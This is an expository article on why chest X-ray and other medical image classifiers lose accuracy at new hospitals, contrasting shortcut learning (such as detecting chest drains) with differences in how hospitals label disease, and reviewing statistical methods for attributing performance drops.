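# Spurious correlations or concept shift: why medical imaging classifiers fail at new hospitals

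## Two explanations for a classifier that fails at a new hospital

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers train it on images from one or a few hospitals, and it often does worse on images from other hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of neural network on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every network on the other three. The networks did well on held-out images from the collection they were trained on and usually much worse on the others.

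Researchers give two main explanations for these failures. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Or it may have learned to recognise the disease but score lower because staff at the new hospital apply the label differently. This difference in labelling, where the same image would get different labels at different hospitals, is called concept shift.

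### One set of missed cases, two accounts

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat a larger collapse with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. In an invented example, a team trains a pneumothorax classifier on X-rays from one hospital, where it finds 90% of the cases in a held-out test. A new hospital's records list 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax, of which the classifier flags 120 and misses 80.

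One explanation is that the classifier was detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Most of the positive X-rays at the training hospital came from patients who already had a drain, which is bright and easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. The new hospital runs the classifier on patients who have just arrived, and the 80 cases it missed are the ones without a drain.

In the other explanation, the classifier was detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) all along. Radiologists at the training hospital recorded a pneumothorax only if the gap between lung and chest wall was wider than 1 cm, while the new hospital counts every visible gap. The 80 missed cases all have gaps narrower than 1 cm. The classifier gave them low scores, as it was trained to, and those scores are correct by the training hospital's rule.

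Both explanations have real examples. In the data behind *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most X-rays in the pneumothorax class showed chest drains. Those patients had already been treated, so a classifier that relies on drains fails on patients who still need treatment. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes an external test of CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, which did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when the patient had no drain and notably better when more of the positive cases had one.

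Rules about size vary too. In *Automated Radiology Alert System for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Improves Efficiency*, six radiologic technologists graded each pneumothorax by the width of the gap, and "small" meant up to 1 cm in a single area of the lung. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) left small collapses out of their target because they wanted to screen for cases that might be emergencies. Radiologists annotated 13,292 X-rays for the study. According to a summary in *Data mining approaches to pneumothorax detection*, the researchers scored their networks both without the small pneumothoraces and with them counted as positive. A hospital that wants to hear about every small collapse would count as errors many results that are correct under such a network's target.

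### How developers train and score a classifier

The network turns the brightness values of an image into a score between 0 and 1 through a long series of arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers in those steps. For each training image the computer compares the score *p* with the recorded label *y*, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and works out a penalty:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

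If the label is positive, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. The computer then changes the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of images.

The training penalty depends only on the classifier's score and the recorded label. A plastic tube in the image can lower the penalty just as the edge of a lung can, provided that both predict the label. The patient's actual condition affects the penalty only through that label. The same training procedure can therefore produce a classifier that relies on a shortcut or one that faithfully copies one hospital's labelling habits.

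Developers keep some patients out of training. Rafferty and Rajan, for instance, put 80% of each collection into training, 10% into a validation set for tuning and 10% into a test set, with no patient in more than one part. An internal test uses held-out patients from the training site, while an external test uses patients from another site.

Developers turn scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and calling every case above it positive. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags (120 out of 200, or 60%, in the example above), and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5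 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One network that Rafferty and Rajan trained on the American NIH collection had an AUROC, averaged over six labels, of 0.914 in its internal test and 0.882 on the Spanish PadChest collection, so it ranked the Spanish images nearly as well as the American ones. But with the threshold carried over from the training site, average specificity fell from 0.755 to 0.175, which means a false alarm on more than four in five negative images. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, chose the best threshold afresh for each test set, so that a poorly placed threshold would not be mistaken for a failure to generalise. Keeping the threshold fixed is closer to what happens when a hospital buys a product and starts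 using it.

A fall in AUROC is more serious than a misplaced threshold, but it does not by itself show that the network relies on a shortcut. AUROC can also fall if the new hospital labels small lung collapses as positive, the training hospital labelled them as negative, and the network scores them like healthy lungs. In that case, the network still ranks images as well as before by the training hospital's rule.

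### Where the labels come from

A model's reference standard is the source of the labels that researchers score it against. The cheapest source is radiologists' routine reports, which a program can search for disease names. Radiologists can instead reread the images to label them, but this is slow and expensive. CT scans and biopsies give more direct evidence of disease, but few patients have them. The Japanese JSRT collection, with lung nodules confirmed by CT, has only 247 images.

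Five much larger collections recur throughout the research on chest X-rays.

| Collection | Origin | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | Text-mining of reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | Text-mining of reports; radiologists for the validation and test sets |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | Two text-mining tools |
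| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 160,868 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi | 18,000 | Radiologists reading the images |

The NIH collection began with eight diseases and grew to fourteen. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, ran two programs that recognise disease names in radiology reports, then applied hand-written grammar rules to discard negated and uncertain mentions. On 900 reports marked by human annotators, 94.3% of the resulting pneumothorax labels were right, and the method found 98.8% of the pneumothoraces. Those figures measure agreement with the text of the report, not whether the radiologist was right or how large a collapse had to be before the radiologist mentioned it. In two sample reports relevant to the pneumothorax example, one patient has a chest tube and no pneumothorax, and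 another has a small pneumothorax after a biopsy, which the program counts as positive.

Developers also need a rule for reports that express doubt. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate "uncertain" label for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax". In its training data, 4,576 studies are positive for pneumonia and 15,658 are uncertain. A developer who treats uncertain as positive therefore has more than four times as many pneumonia cases as one who treats it as negative, from the same images and reports. The evaluation labels came from radiologists rather than the program. Three radiologists labelled 200 validation studies, and the consensus of five others set the labels for 500 test studies.

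*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) applied the CheXpert program and a second tool, NegBio, to the reports of emergency department patients. The tools disagreed on pneumothorax in only 0.6% of studies. However, both used the same list of phrases to find each disease, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

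Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27% of the *PadChest* reports by hand and trained a neural network on those to label the rest. They also separated findings, which are visible in the image, from diagnoses. They classed pneumonia as a diagnosis because doctors identify it from laboratory tests, symptoms and physical examination as well as the X-ray, and differ in how they weigh this evidence.

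VinDr-CXR is the only one of the five in which radiologists labelled every released image from the image itself. In *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam et al., 2020), three radiologists independently labelled each training image. For each test image, two radiologists with more experience reviewed three such readings and settled any disagreements. The readers did not see the patients' clinical information. A Boston radiologist who knew that a patient had a fever might well have written "pneumonia" in the report on an X-ray that the Hanoi readers, seeing only the image, would have labelled clear. Some concept shift is therefore to be expected when a classifier is trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on VinDr-CXR.

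### The true state and the recorded label

Hospitals differ in other ways that can lower a classifier's scores. A prevalence shift is a difference in how common or how severe the disease is. Pneumothorax is positive in 9.2% of CheXpert's training studies and in 0.39% of VinDr-CXR's training images. Much of that gap must come from differences between the patients, though labelling rules may account for part of it. An acquisition shift is a difference in how the images are made. *RadEdit* (2023) attributes it to scanners and imaging protocols, which affect contrast, resolution, the patient's position and the markings on the image.

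A shortcut belongs to the model rather than the data. It is the network's reliance on a spurious correlation, such as the statistical link between drains and the pneumothorax label. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, including pen marks beside skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19. A network that relies on such a link will score well until something at a new site weakens it, which may be a change in who gets an X-ray, when, or on which machine.

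Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify the differences between sites by cause and effect. They first ask whether the label would have changed if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" would have changed, because it is based on how the lesion looks, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would have stayed the same, because it is a proxy for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have used blood tests.

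X is the image, Y is the label, Z is the patient's real anatomy, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the label given the image. A prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), and an acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), the way anatomy turns into an image. Castro and colleagues call a change in class definitions an annotation shift, and write it as a change in P(Y|X). Their examples are health centres that use different grading scales, or that have trainees label images instead of senior radiologists.

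Y stands for the disease in a prevalence shift, but for what someone recorded about the disease in an annotation shift. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, separates the two meanings. Y_true is the patient's actual disease or its severity, and Y_label is the recorded label. Annotation shift is then a change in P(Y_label | Y_true).

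In the pneumothorax example, the true state is the width of the gap. For a 3 cm gap, the probability of a positive label is close to 1 at both hospitals. For a 0.8 cm gap, it is close to 0 at the training hospital and close to 1 at the new one, and that difference is the annotation shift. The new definition of the shift also excludes some changes in P(Y|X) that the old one included. Suppose a new scanner makes the same collapse look different, but the radiologists adapt and give each patient the same label as before. P(Y|X) has changed because the images have, but the radiologists still define a positive case the same way.

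The term "concept shift" is also used loosely. Cohen and colleagues use it for chest X-ray collections whose labels follow different ideas of a disease, and suggest that this is partly because radiologists follow different schools of thought. The formal definition they borrow covers any change in P(Y|X), whatever the cause. Here, "concept shift" means only a difference in how sites define or apply the label, caused by annotation shift, and the wider meaning is called "a change in P(Y|X)". Some work excludes such changes by definition. For instance, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift as the case where images vary between sites but P(Y|X) stays fixed.

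The true state is rarely on record, which is why the data alone often cannot show which kind of change has taken place.

### Why the diagnosis matters

If the classifier depends on drains, the developers have to change the training data or the model. They might collect X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, and of patients who still have a drain after the lung has healed. For that they need to know which images show a drain, and CheXpert has no such label. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used drain labels that earlier researchers had made for a subset to train a second network to detect drains, and kept only the images on which that network was confident. The second network's AUROC was 0.84 on a test of just 60 images, so some of the drain labels it produced are wrong.

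If the hospitals define pneumothorax differently, people at the two sites have to agree on what counts as one, and more pictures of drains will not help. Castro and colleagues warn that this may require "tedious and time-consuming" recalibration of labels, or fresh annotation of some of the images. A new threshold may be enough if the classifier's scores rise steadily with the size of the collapse, because a lower threshold will then pick up smaller collapses. If the classifier detects drains instead, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

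A hospital could retrain the classifier on its own images and labels without settling the question, but Cohen and colleagues advise against this because the model will probably just adapt to local biases in the labels. Their advice is too strong for a hospital that has good reasons for its definition and wants a classifier that follows it. But the warning is fair, because a better local score may only mean that the model imitates local labeling habits more closely.

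Other shifts have different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that lightly recalibrating the scores can often correct for a prevalence shift, and that adjusting the images to a common appearance can correct for an acquisition shift. Recalibrating for prevalence when the scanner is the real cause can make a model's probabilities considerably worse. Their method for telling these shifts apart uses images and model outputs but no labels from the new site, so it cannot detect a shift when only the hospital's definition of the label has changed.

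A shortcut and a concept shift can also occur together, and their effects are hard to separate because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain. If 50 of the 80 missed cases are small and the other 30 are large but untreated, the new hospital's wider definition could account for the 50 and dependence on drains for the 30. But a network that had learned only to detect drains would have missed all 80, so the 50 small cases fit either explanation.

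## Why statistics on images and labels cannot separate the two on their own

A developer who wants to know why a classifier missed 80 cases might ask both hospitals for thousands more labelled X-rays. With enough of them, the developer could estimate P(Y|X), the probability of a positive label given the image, at each hospital. But a difference between the two estimates would not identify the cause, because P(Y|X) changes both when a spurious correlation weakens and when a hospital redefines the disease.

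### A worked example

Suppose that half the patients at site A have a disease, and that each image may show two features, C and S. C is a true sign of the disease, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung. It appears in 80% of diseased patients and, because a skin fold can look similar, in 20% of healthy ones. S is an artefact, such as the marker that a portable X-ray machine leaves on its images. Staff at site A use the portable machine mainly for very ill patients, so S appears in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. C and S occur independently among diseased patients and among healthy ones. Every label correctly records whether the patient has the disease.

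Some images show C but not S. Diseased patients with such images make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 of all patients, and healthy ones make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. So

P(disease | C present, S absent) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.31

At site B, staff choose the machine regardless of how ill the patient is, and S appears in half of each group. The two shares become 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability of disease given the same image rises from 31% to 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%. In this artefact scenario, the rise occurs even though nobody has changed how they label patients.

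In the labelling scenario, the portable machine is used on the same kinds of patients as at site A, but site B records only half of its diseased patients as positive, and which half does not depend on C or S. The probability of a positive label for an image with C and without S is then half of 0.31, or 0.15.

The table gives the probability of a positive label for every kind of image.

| Features in the image | Site A | Site B, artefact scenario | Site B, labelling scenario |
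|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| C only | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| S only | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| C, with or without S | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| S, with or without C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A classifier that learned site A's probabilities and flagged every image above 0.5 would flag exactly the images with S. It would agree with the labels for 90% of patients at site A, 50% in the artefact scenario and 70% in the labelling scenario. A classifier that used only C would agree for 80%, 80% and 65%. P(Y|X) describes the data, not the model, so it changes by the same amount whichever classifier the hospital uses. Even a large change therefore does not show that a model relies on a shortcut.

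### What outside knowledge would settle the question

Someone who knows that C is a true sign can tell the two scenarios apart from P(label | C) alone, which stays at 0.80 in the artefact scenario and falls to 0.40 in the labelling scenario. But someone who mistook S for the true sign would look at P(label | S) instead. In the artefact scenario it falls from 0.90 to 0.50, so they would wrongly conclude that site B labels more strictly.

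More data would not correct that mistake. Suppose that S is a faint haze in the lung instead of a marker, and that radiologists count it as disease at site A but disregard it at site B. Every count of images and labels would stay the same, but the numbers in the artefact column would now reflect a difference in labelling. An image with haze alone gets a positive label 69% of the time at site A but only 20% of the time at site B, the same rate as an image with neither feature. C and S also appear together less often at site B, which a different mix of patients could explain.

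The algebra shows where the information is missing. If healthy patients never get a positive label, and the label depends on the image only through the disease, then

P(positive label | X) = P(positive label | disease) × P(disease | X)

For an image with C and without S, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.31 at site A, 1 × 0.80 in the artefact scenario and 0.5 × 0.31 in the labelling scenario. Hospital records give only the product. A product of 0.15 could also mean that site B records every diseased patient but such images are a weaker sign of disease there. As Ianatchkova notes, a change in P(Y|X) is evidence of annotation shift only if we also assume that the same true state produces comparable images at both sites.

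Knowing the true sign is still not enough if the disease is rarer at site B. If one patient in seven there had the disease and all of them got a positive label, P(label | C) would also be 0.40. C would then appear in about 29% of images instead of 50%, so one could detect the difference by counting how often it appears. That check also assumes that C is equally common at both sites among diseased patients, and likewise among healthy ones.

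In this example, the images themselves help distinguish the two scenarios. In the labelling scenario, site B's images are just like site A's, while in the artefact scenario C and S appear together in 25% of images instead of 37%. But real hospitals usually differ in their scanners and patients, so the images would usually differ in the labelling scenario too. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a single shift can change both P(X), the distribution of the images, and P(Y|X), and that methods designed for one kind of change cannot deal with the combination. It also gives a simple example in which a change in P(X) alone could have several different causes.

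Distinguishing spurious correlations from concept shift requires information from outside the two sets of records. This could be medical knowledge of which features are signs of the disease, or new labels for the same images, as in a relabelling test.

### Splitting a fall in performance into parts

Estimating P(Y|X) for whole images is very hard because no two X-rays are identical. Several methods instead calculate how much of the drop in a model's performance comes from a change in the images and how much from a change in P(Y|X).

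Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in a model's average error into three terms. Let R_A(x) be the average error on images like x under site A's labels, and R_B(x) the same under site B's. The two are comparable only for images that occur at both sites. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to images that are common at both. Its density is proportional to p_A(x) p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x)), where p_A and p_B are the densities of the images at the two sites. The three terms are:

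- **E_shared[R_A] − E_A[R_A]**: the labels stay as at site A while the images change from site A's mix to the shared mix. This term is large if site B has more of the images that the model already found difficult.
- **E_shared[R_B − R_A]**: the images stay fixed and the labels change from site A's to site B's. This is the part due to a change in P(Y|X).
- **E_B[R_B] − E_shared[R_B]**: the labels stay as at site B while the images change from the shared mix to site B's. This term is large if the model does badly on images that were rare or absent in training.

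To estimate the terms, the researchers train a second classifier to predict which site each example came from, and give more weight to examples whose site it cannot predict. The method needs labelled examples from both sites, and the two sites' inputs have to overlap. If the second classifier could identify the hospital from almost every X-ray, the estimate for P(Y|X) would depend on a few images.

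Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. When they trained it only on people aged 25 or under, the decomposition correctly attributed most of the drop in performance to unfamiliar examples, and adding older people raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. They also trained the model in West Virginia without information on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The decomposition attributed much of the fall to a change in P(Y|X), and adding education to the model raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Although both states defined employment the same way, P(Y|X) changed because the model lacked a relevant variable whose distribution differed between them.

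In the worked example, error for the classifier that flags every image with S rises by 40 percentage points in the artefact scenario. The three terms contribute 3, 29 and 8 points, and the middle one is the change in P(Y|X). In the labelling scenario, error rises by 20 points, all from the change in P(Y|X). A large P(Y|X) term is therefore consistent with either explanation.

For real images, Cai and colleagues replace X with the features in the network's last layers, which makes the two scenarios even harder to tell apart. If those features record only whether S is present, they have the same distribution at both sites, because S appears in half of all images in every column of the table. The decomposition would then attribute the whole fall to the labels in both scenarios, 40 points in one and 20 in the other.

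The researchers' own test on satellite photographs shows how much the result depends on the network. They trained land-use classifiers on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, changes in the features accounted for most of the loss. For a network trained with DANN, a method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart, changes in the features accounted for less of the loss and changes in the labels given the features accounted for much more. The DANN network did no better overall. Both networks used the same photographs and labels, so a large "label" term can come from the way a network represents the images.

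### Attribution with a known causal graph

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, allow more than two causes. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. The graph splits the data distribution into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. The researchers then estimate the model's error if only some of the factors changed from their form at site A to that at site B. They divide the total change in error among the factors using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Each factor gets the average change in error it produces when the factors switch one at a time, across every possible order.

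The method assumes that the causal graph is known, that every variable in it has been observed, that the factors change independently, and that anything that can occur at the new site can also occur at the training site. Zhang and colleagues show why the graph is needed, using a model that predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number. In the first version of their example, Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the second, X causes Y and the average of X moves by the same amount. The squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both versions, but the change is due to the distribution of Y in the first and the distribution of X in the second. Data on X and Y generally cannot show which one causes the other, so the graph has to come from another source.

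Their test on coloured handwritten digits is the closest to the worked example. They labelled 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured the images so that colour matched the resulting label 85% of the time. A network with ordinary training relied on colour. When the researchers changed how often colour matched the label, their method correctly attributed the whole fall in accuracy to the change in P(colour | label). A second network, trained with a technique that discourages reliance on colour, lost almost no accuracy from that change. It did lose accuracy when they changed the share of flipped labels, which is the test's nearest equivalent to an annotation shift. In their graph, this is a change in P(image | colour, label).

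So the method can separate an artefact from a change in labelling, but this test was easier than working with hospital data in two ways. The researchers knew the colour of every image, whereas few X-ray collections record which images show a drain or a marker. They also chose the colours after flipping the labels, so colour depended on the recorded label. In a hospital, whether staff use a portable machine depends on how ill the patient is, not on the label recorded later.

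This second point changes the result in the worked example. If the graph has the recorded label causing S, and both influencing the rest of the image, the method would correctly attribute all 40 points to P(S | label) in the artefact scenario. In the labelling scenario, it would attribute about 17 of the 20 points to P(S | label) and 3 to P(label), even though the artefact is as common among diseased patients as before. This happens because half of the diseased patients now have negative labels and most of their images show S, which raises the share of negative-label patients with S from 10% to 37%. A developer who trusted this result would try to remove an artefact, although the actual cause was a change in the hospital's labelling.

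A graph with separate nodes for the disease and the recorded label would give the right answer, since only P(label | disease) changes. But the method needs data on every variable in the graph, and hospitals usually lack data on the patient's true state.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on medical data, where they did not fully know the true causes. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest, after deliberately reducing the number of older patients in the training data, and applied it to four hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients to the training data cut the performance gap by 36.6%, which is good evidence that the method had found a real cause.

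For medical images, the researchers used Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals used for detecting tumours. They assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label the slides by looking at them, so they divided the fall in accuracy between hospitals into only two parts, changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). They attributed most of the fall to P(X). This suggests that differences in labelling were not the main problem there, if the features extracted from the slides kept the relevant information. A large share for P(Y|X) would have been harder to interpret, because with only two factors, a weakened spurious correlation and a new definition of the label both count towards it.

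### A breakdown by variable

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, break down a fall in performance without needing a full causal graph. They divide the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and other variables, such as diagnosis codes. They first switch the distribution of the baseline variables to that of the new site, then the distribution of the other inputs given the baseline variables, and finally that of the outcome given all the inputs. The change in performance at each step is one term in the breakdown. The method gives a confidence interval for each term, but it needs labelled data from both sites and enough overlap between them.

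The next table shows the results of applying the methods to the classifier that flags every image with S. Each cell gives the rise in error, in percentage points, that the method attributes to a change in the images or to a change in the labels given the images.

| Method | Artefact scenario: images | Artefact scenario: labels given images | Labelling scenario: images | Labelling scenario: labels given images |
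|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 11 | 29 | 0 | 20 |
| Cai and colleagues, using features that record only S | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with two factors | 11 | 29 | 0 | 20 |
| Feng and colleagues | 7 | 33 | 0 | 20 |

Feng and colleagues then break the terms down by variable. For the outcome term, they ask how much of the change in error they can explain by adjusting the model's old risk estimates, with or without using a particular variable. In the labelling scenario every risk has halved, so a general adjustment explains the whole change and using C or S adds nothing. A general adjustment also explains the whole change in the artefact scenario, but only because the example has just four kinds of image, each with a different risk at site A, so the old risk is enough to identify the kind of image. With many more features, using S would probably explain noticeably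 more than a general adjustment.

Even then, the developer would have to decide why S stands out. Feng and colleagues list several reasons a variable might matter to the outcome term: its relationship to the outcome may really differ between sites, the sites may differ in measurement error or in how they define the outcome, or another variable that predicts the outcome may be missing. A scanner marker and a haze that only one hospital counts as disease could therefore both stand out.

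Feng and colleagues tested the method on records with named variables rather than on images. A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days was right 70% of the time for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. The inputs accounted for most of that fall, and two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health contributed the most. The accuracy of a second model, which predicts whether a person has public health insurance, fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The outcome term accounted for most of this fall, and income was the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may be the reason, but the decomposition cannot establish this.

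### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of attribution to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The study used scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. Its graph has one factor for how a scanner produces an image and another for how an annotator outlines it. The study divides the loss in performance between the two factors with Shapley values. It measures performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines match perfectly and 0 when they do not overlap.

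When the researchers trained a network on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's, they attributed an average performance loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to image acquisition. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, they attributed 6.5% to acquisition and 2.6% to annotation. Both times they attributed the larger share to the expected cause, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations between 5.8% and 9.1%. They also recommend checking the method on synthetic data where the true causes are known.

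The method of Gordaliza and colleagues comes closer than the others to measuring an annotation shift, because they knew who had drawn each outline. However, their graph does not include spurious correlations. If an artefact became less closely linked to lesions at a new centre, the probability of an outline given the scan would change, and the method would count this change as a difference between annotators. In the artefact scenario, the same two-way split would attribute most of the loss to annotation, although the labelling had not changed.

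*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) presents SGShift, a method for finding the features behind a change in P(Y|X). It adjusts the old model with as few features as possible until the model recovers the performance lost at the new site. In tests on partly synthetic data where the changed features were known, SGShift found them much more reliably than the alternatives tested.

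In the artefact scenario, a method of this kind would identify S. The log-odds of disease at site A are the sum of two terms, one for C (log 4 if it is present, −log 4 if not) and one for S (log 9 or −log 9). At site B the S term drops to zero and the C term stays the same, so changing the S term alone repairs the model. The method would also identify S in the haze example, which has the same probabilities, so a developer would need to know whether S is a scanner marker to tell the two apart. The method also needs named features, which an X-ray does not have until someone identifies them.

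*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* cites earlier evidence that changes in P(Y|X), which it calls concept shift, are the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of data. That evidence covers changes due to missing variables and weakened spurious correlations as well as new label definitions, so it does not show that hospitals often label differently.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* also treats all changes in P(Y|X) as one class, for which neither standard transfer learning nor the usual ways of adapting a model to a new site can guarantee good results. This is too pessimistic for some differences in labelling. In the labelling scenario, halving the scores of a model that had learned site A's probabilities would make all of them correct. No such simple fix works in the artefact scenario, where scores must rise from 0.31 to 0.80 for images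 with C alone and fall from 0.69 to 0.20 for images with S alone.

### Identifying a shift without new labels

All the methods above need labels from the new site, but the method by Roschewitz and colleagues (MICCAI 2025) needs only images. It classifies a shift as prevalence shift, covariate shift (a change in the images caused by scanners or by the mix of patients), or a mixture of the two.

The method begins with two statistical tests that compare images from the new site with a reference set from the old one. One test compares the classifier's scores, and the other compares features from a second network, trained without labels to summarise ordinary photographs. In a trial with 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, the test on scores detected every prevalence shift but only 5% of changes in the proportion of women. The test on features detected all of those changes and 65% of the prevalence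 shifts.

If either test finds a difference, the method estimates from the classifier's scores how common the disease is at the new site. It then resamples the reference set to match that estimate and runs the tests again:

- If the features no longer differ, the method reports a prevalence shift.
- If the features still differ, but the scores differed before the resampling and no longer do, it reports a mixture.
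- Otherwise it reports a covariate shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues evaluated the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created the shifts by choosing which images to include, for example by raising the share of pneumonia cases in PadChest from 4% to 20%, or by changing the share of images from each scanner. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts, and 75% of mixtures of prevalence shift and a change in the proportion of women. A longer version of the paper, which also uses a set of X-rays that radiologists had relabelled for signs of pneumonia, reports 85% for all mixtures with 1,000 images.

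These are good results for a method that uses no labels, but they apply only to a choice among three types of shift. The images kept their original labels in every trial, so no trial included a concept shift. The published paper's definitions also exclude it. A prevalence shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), and a covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). A new definition of the disease changes P(Y|X) but not the images, so it fits neither.

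One of the paper's reviewers raised the related objection that, without labels, it is hard to tell whether a change in the classifier's scores reflects a change in how common the disease is or a model that generalises poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that hospitals have to monitor classifiers before labels are available, since a biopsy result can take weeks, and that their method looks at image features as well as scores for this reason. The reviewer then recommended accepting the paper. The reply justifies the method as an early warning, but the features and scores still depend only on the images.

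In the labelling scenario, the method would report no shift, even though agreement with the local labels fell from 90% to 70%. In the artefact scenario, with enough images and with features that capture both C and S, it would detect that the two appear together less often. It would still estimate the prevalence at 50%, so resampling would change nothing and it would report a covariate shift. By the paper's definition, a covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) the same at both sites, but for images with C alone it has risen from 0.31 to 0.80.

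## Training at one hospital and testing at another

An external test usually gives one score per disease, and researchers have interpreted these scores very differently. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) trained a network on each of four large chest X-ray collections, tested it on the other three, and described the problem as a change in the distribution of the images. A year later, Cohen and colleagues ran a broader study of the same kind and concluded that the labels had changed instead, making the first strong case for concept shift in chest X-rays.

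### Better on some findings, worse on others

The study began with an odd result from a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained on the NIH collection from Maryland and tested on PadChest, from Spain. The table gives the network's AUROC for five findings, the radiologists' term for abnormalities they see in an image.

| Finding | NIH | PadChest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
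| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

A nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung, and a mass is a larger one. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air, and infiltration is an older, vaguer word for a hazy patch. The same network was much better at detecting pneumonia in Spain than at the hospital where it was trained, but much worse at detecting infiltration there.

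To see how general this was, the researchers trained networks on the five largest sets of labelled images and tested them across the sets. MIMIC-CXR counted as two sets, one with labels from the CheXpert program and one with labels from NegBio. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) presents the software library and networks that came out of this work. The networks have up to 18 outputs, one per finding, and give no prediction for findings that were not labelled in their training set. During training, the developers randomly rotated images by up to 45 degrees, shifted them by up to 15% and rescaled them by up to 10%, so that the networks would depend less on exact position and size.

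In the larger study, too, some findings transferred well and others moderately, while results for the rest depended on the datasets used.

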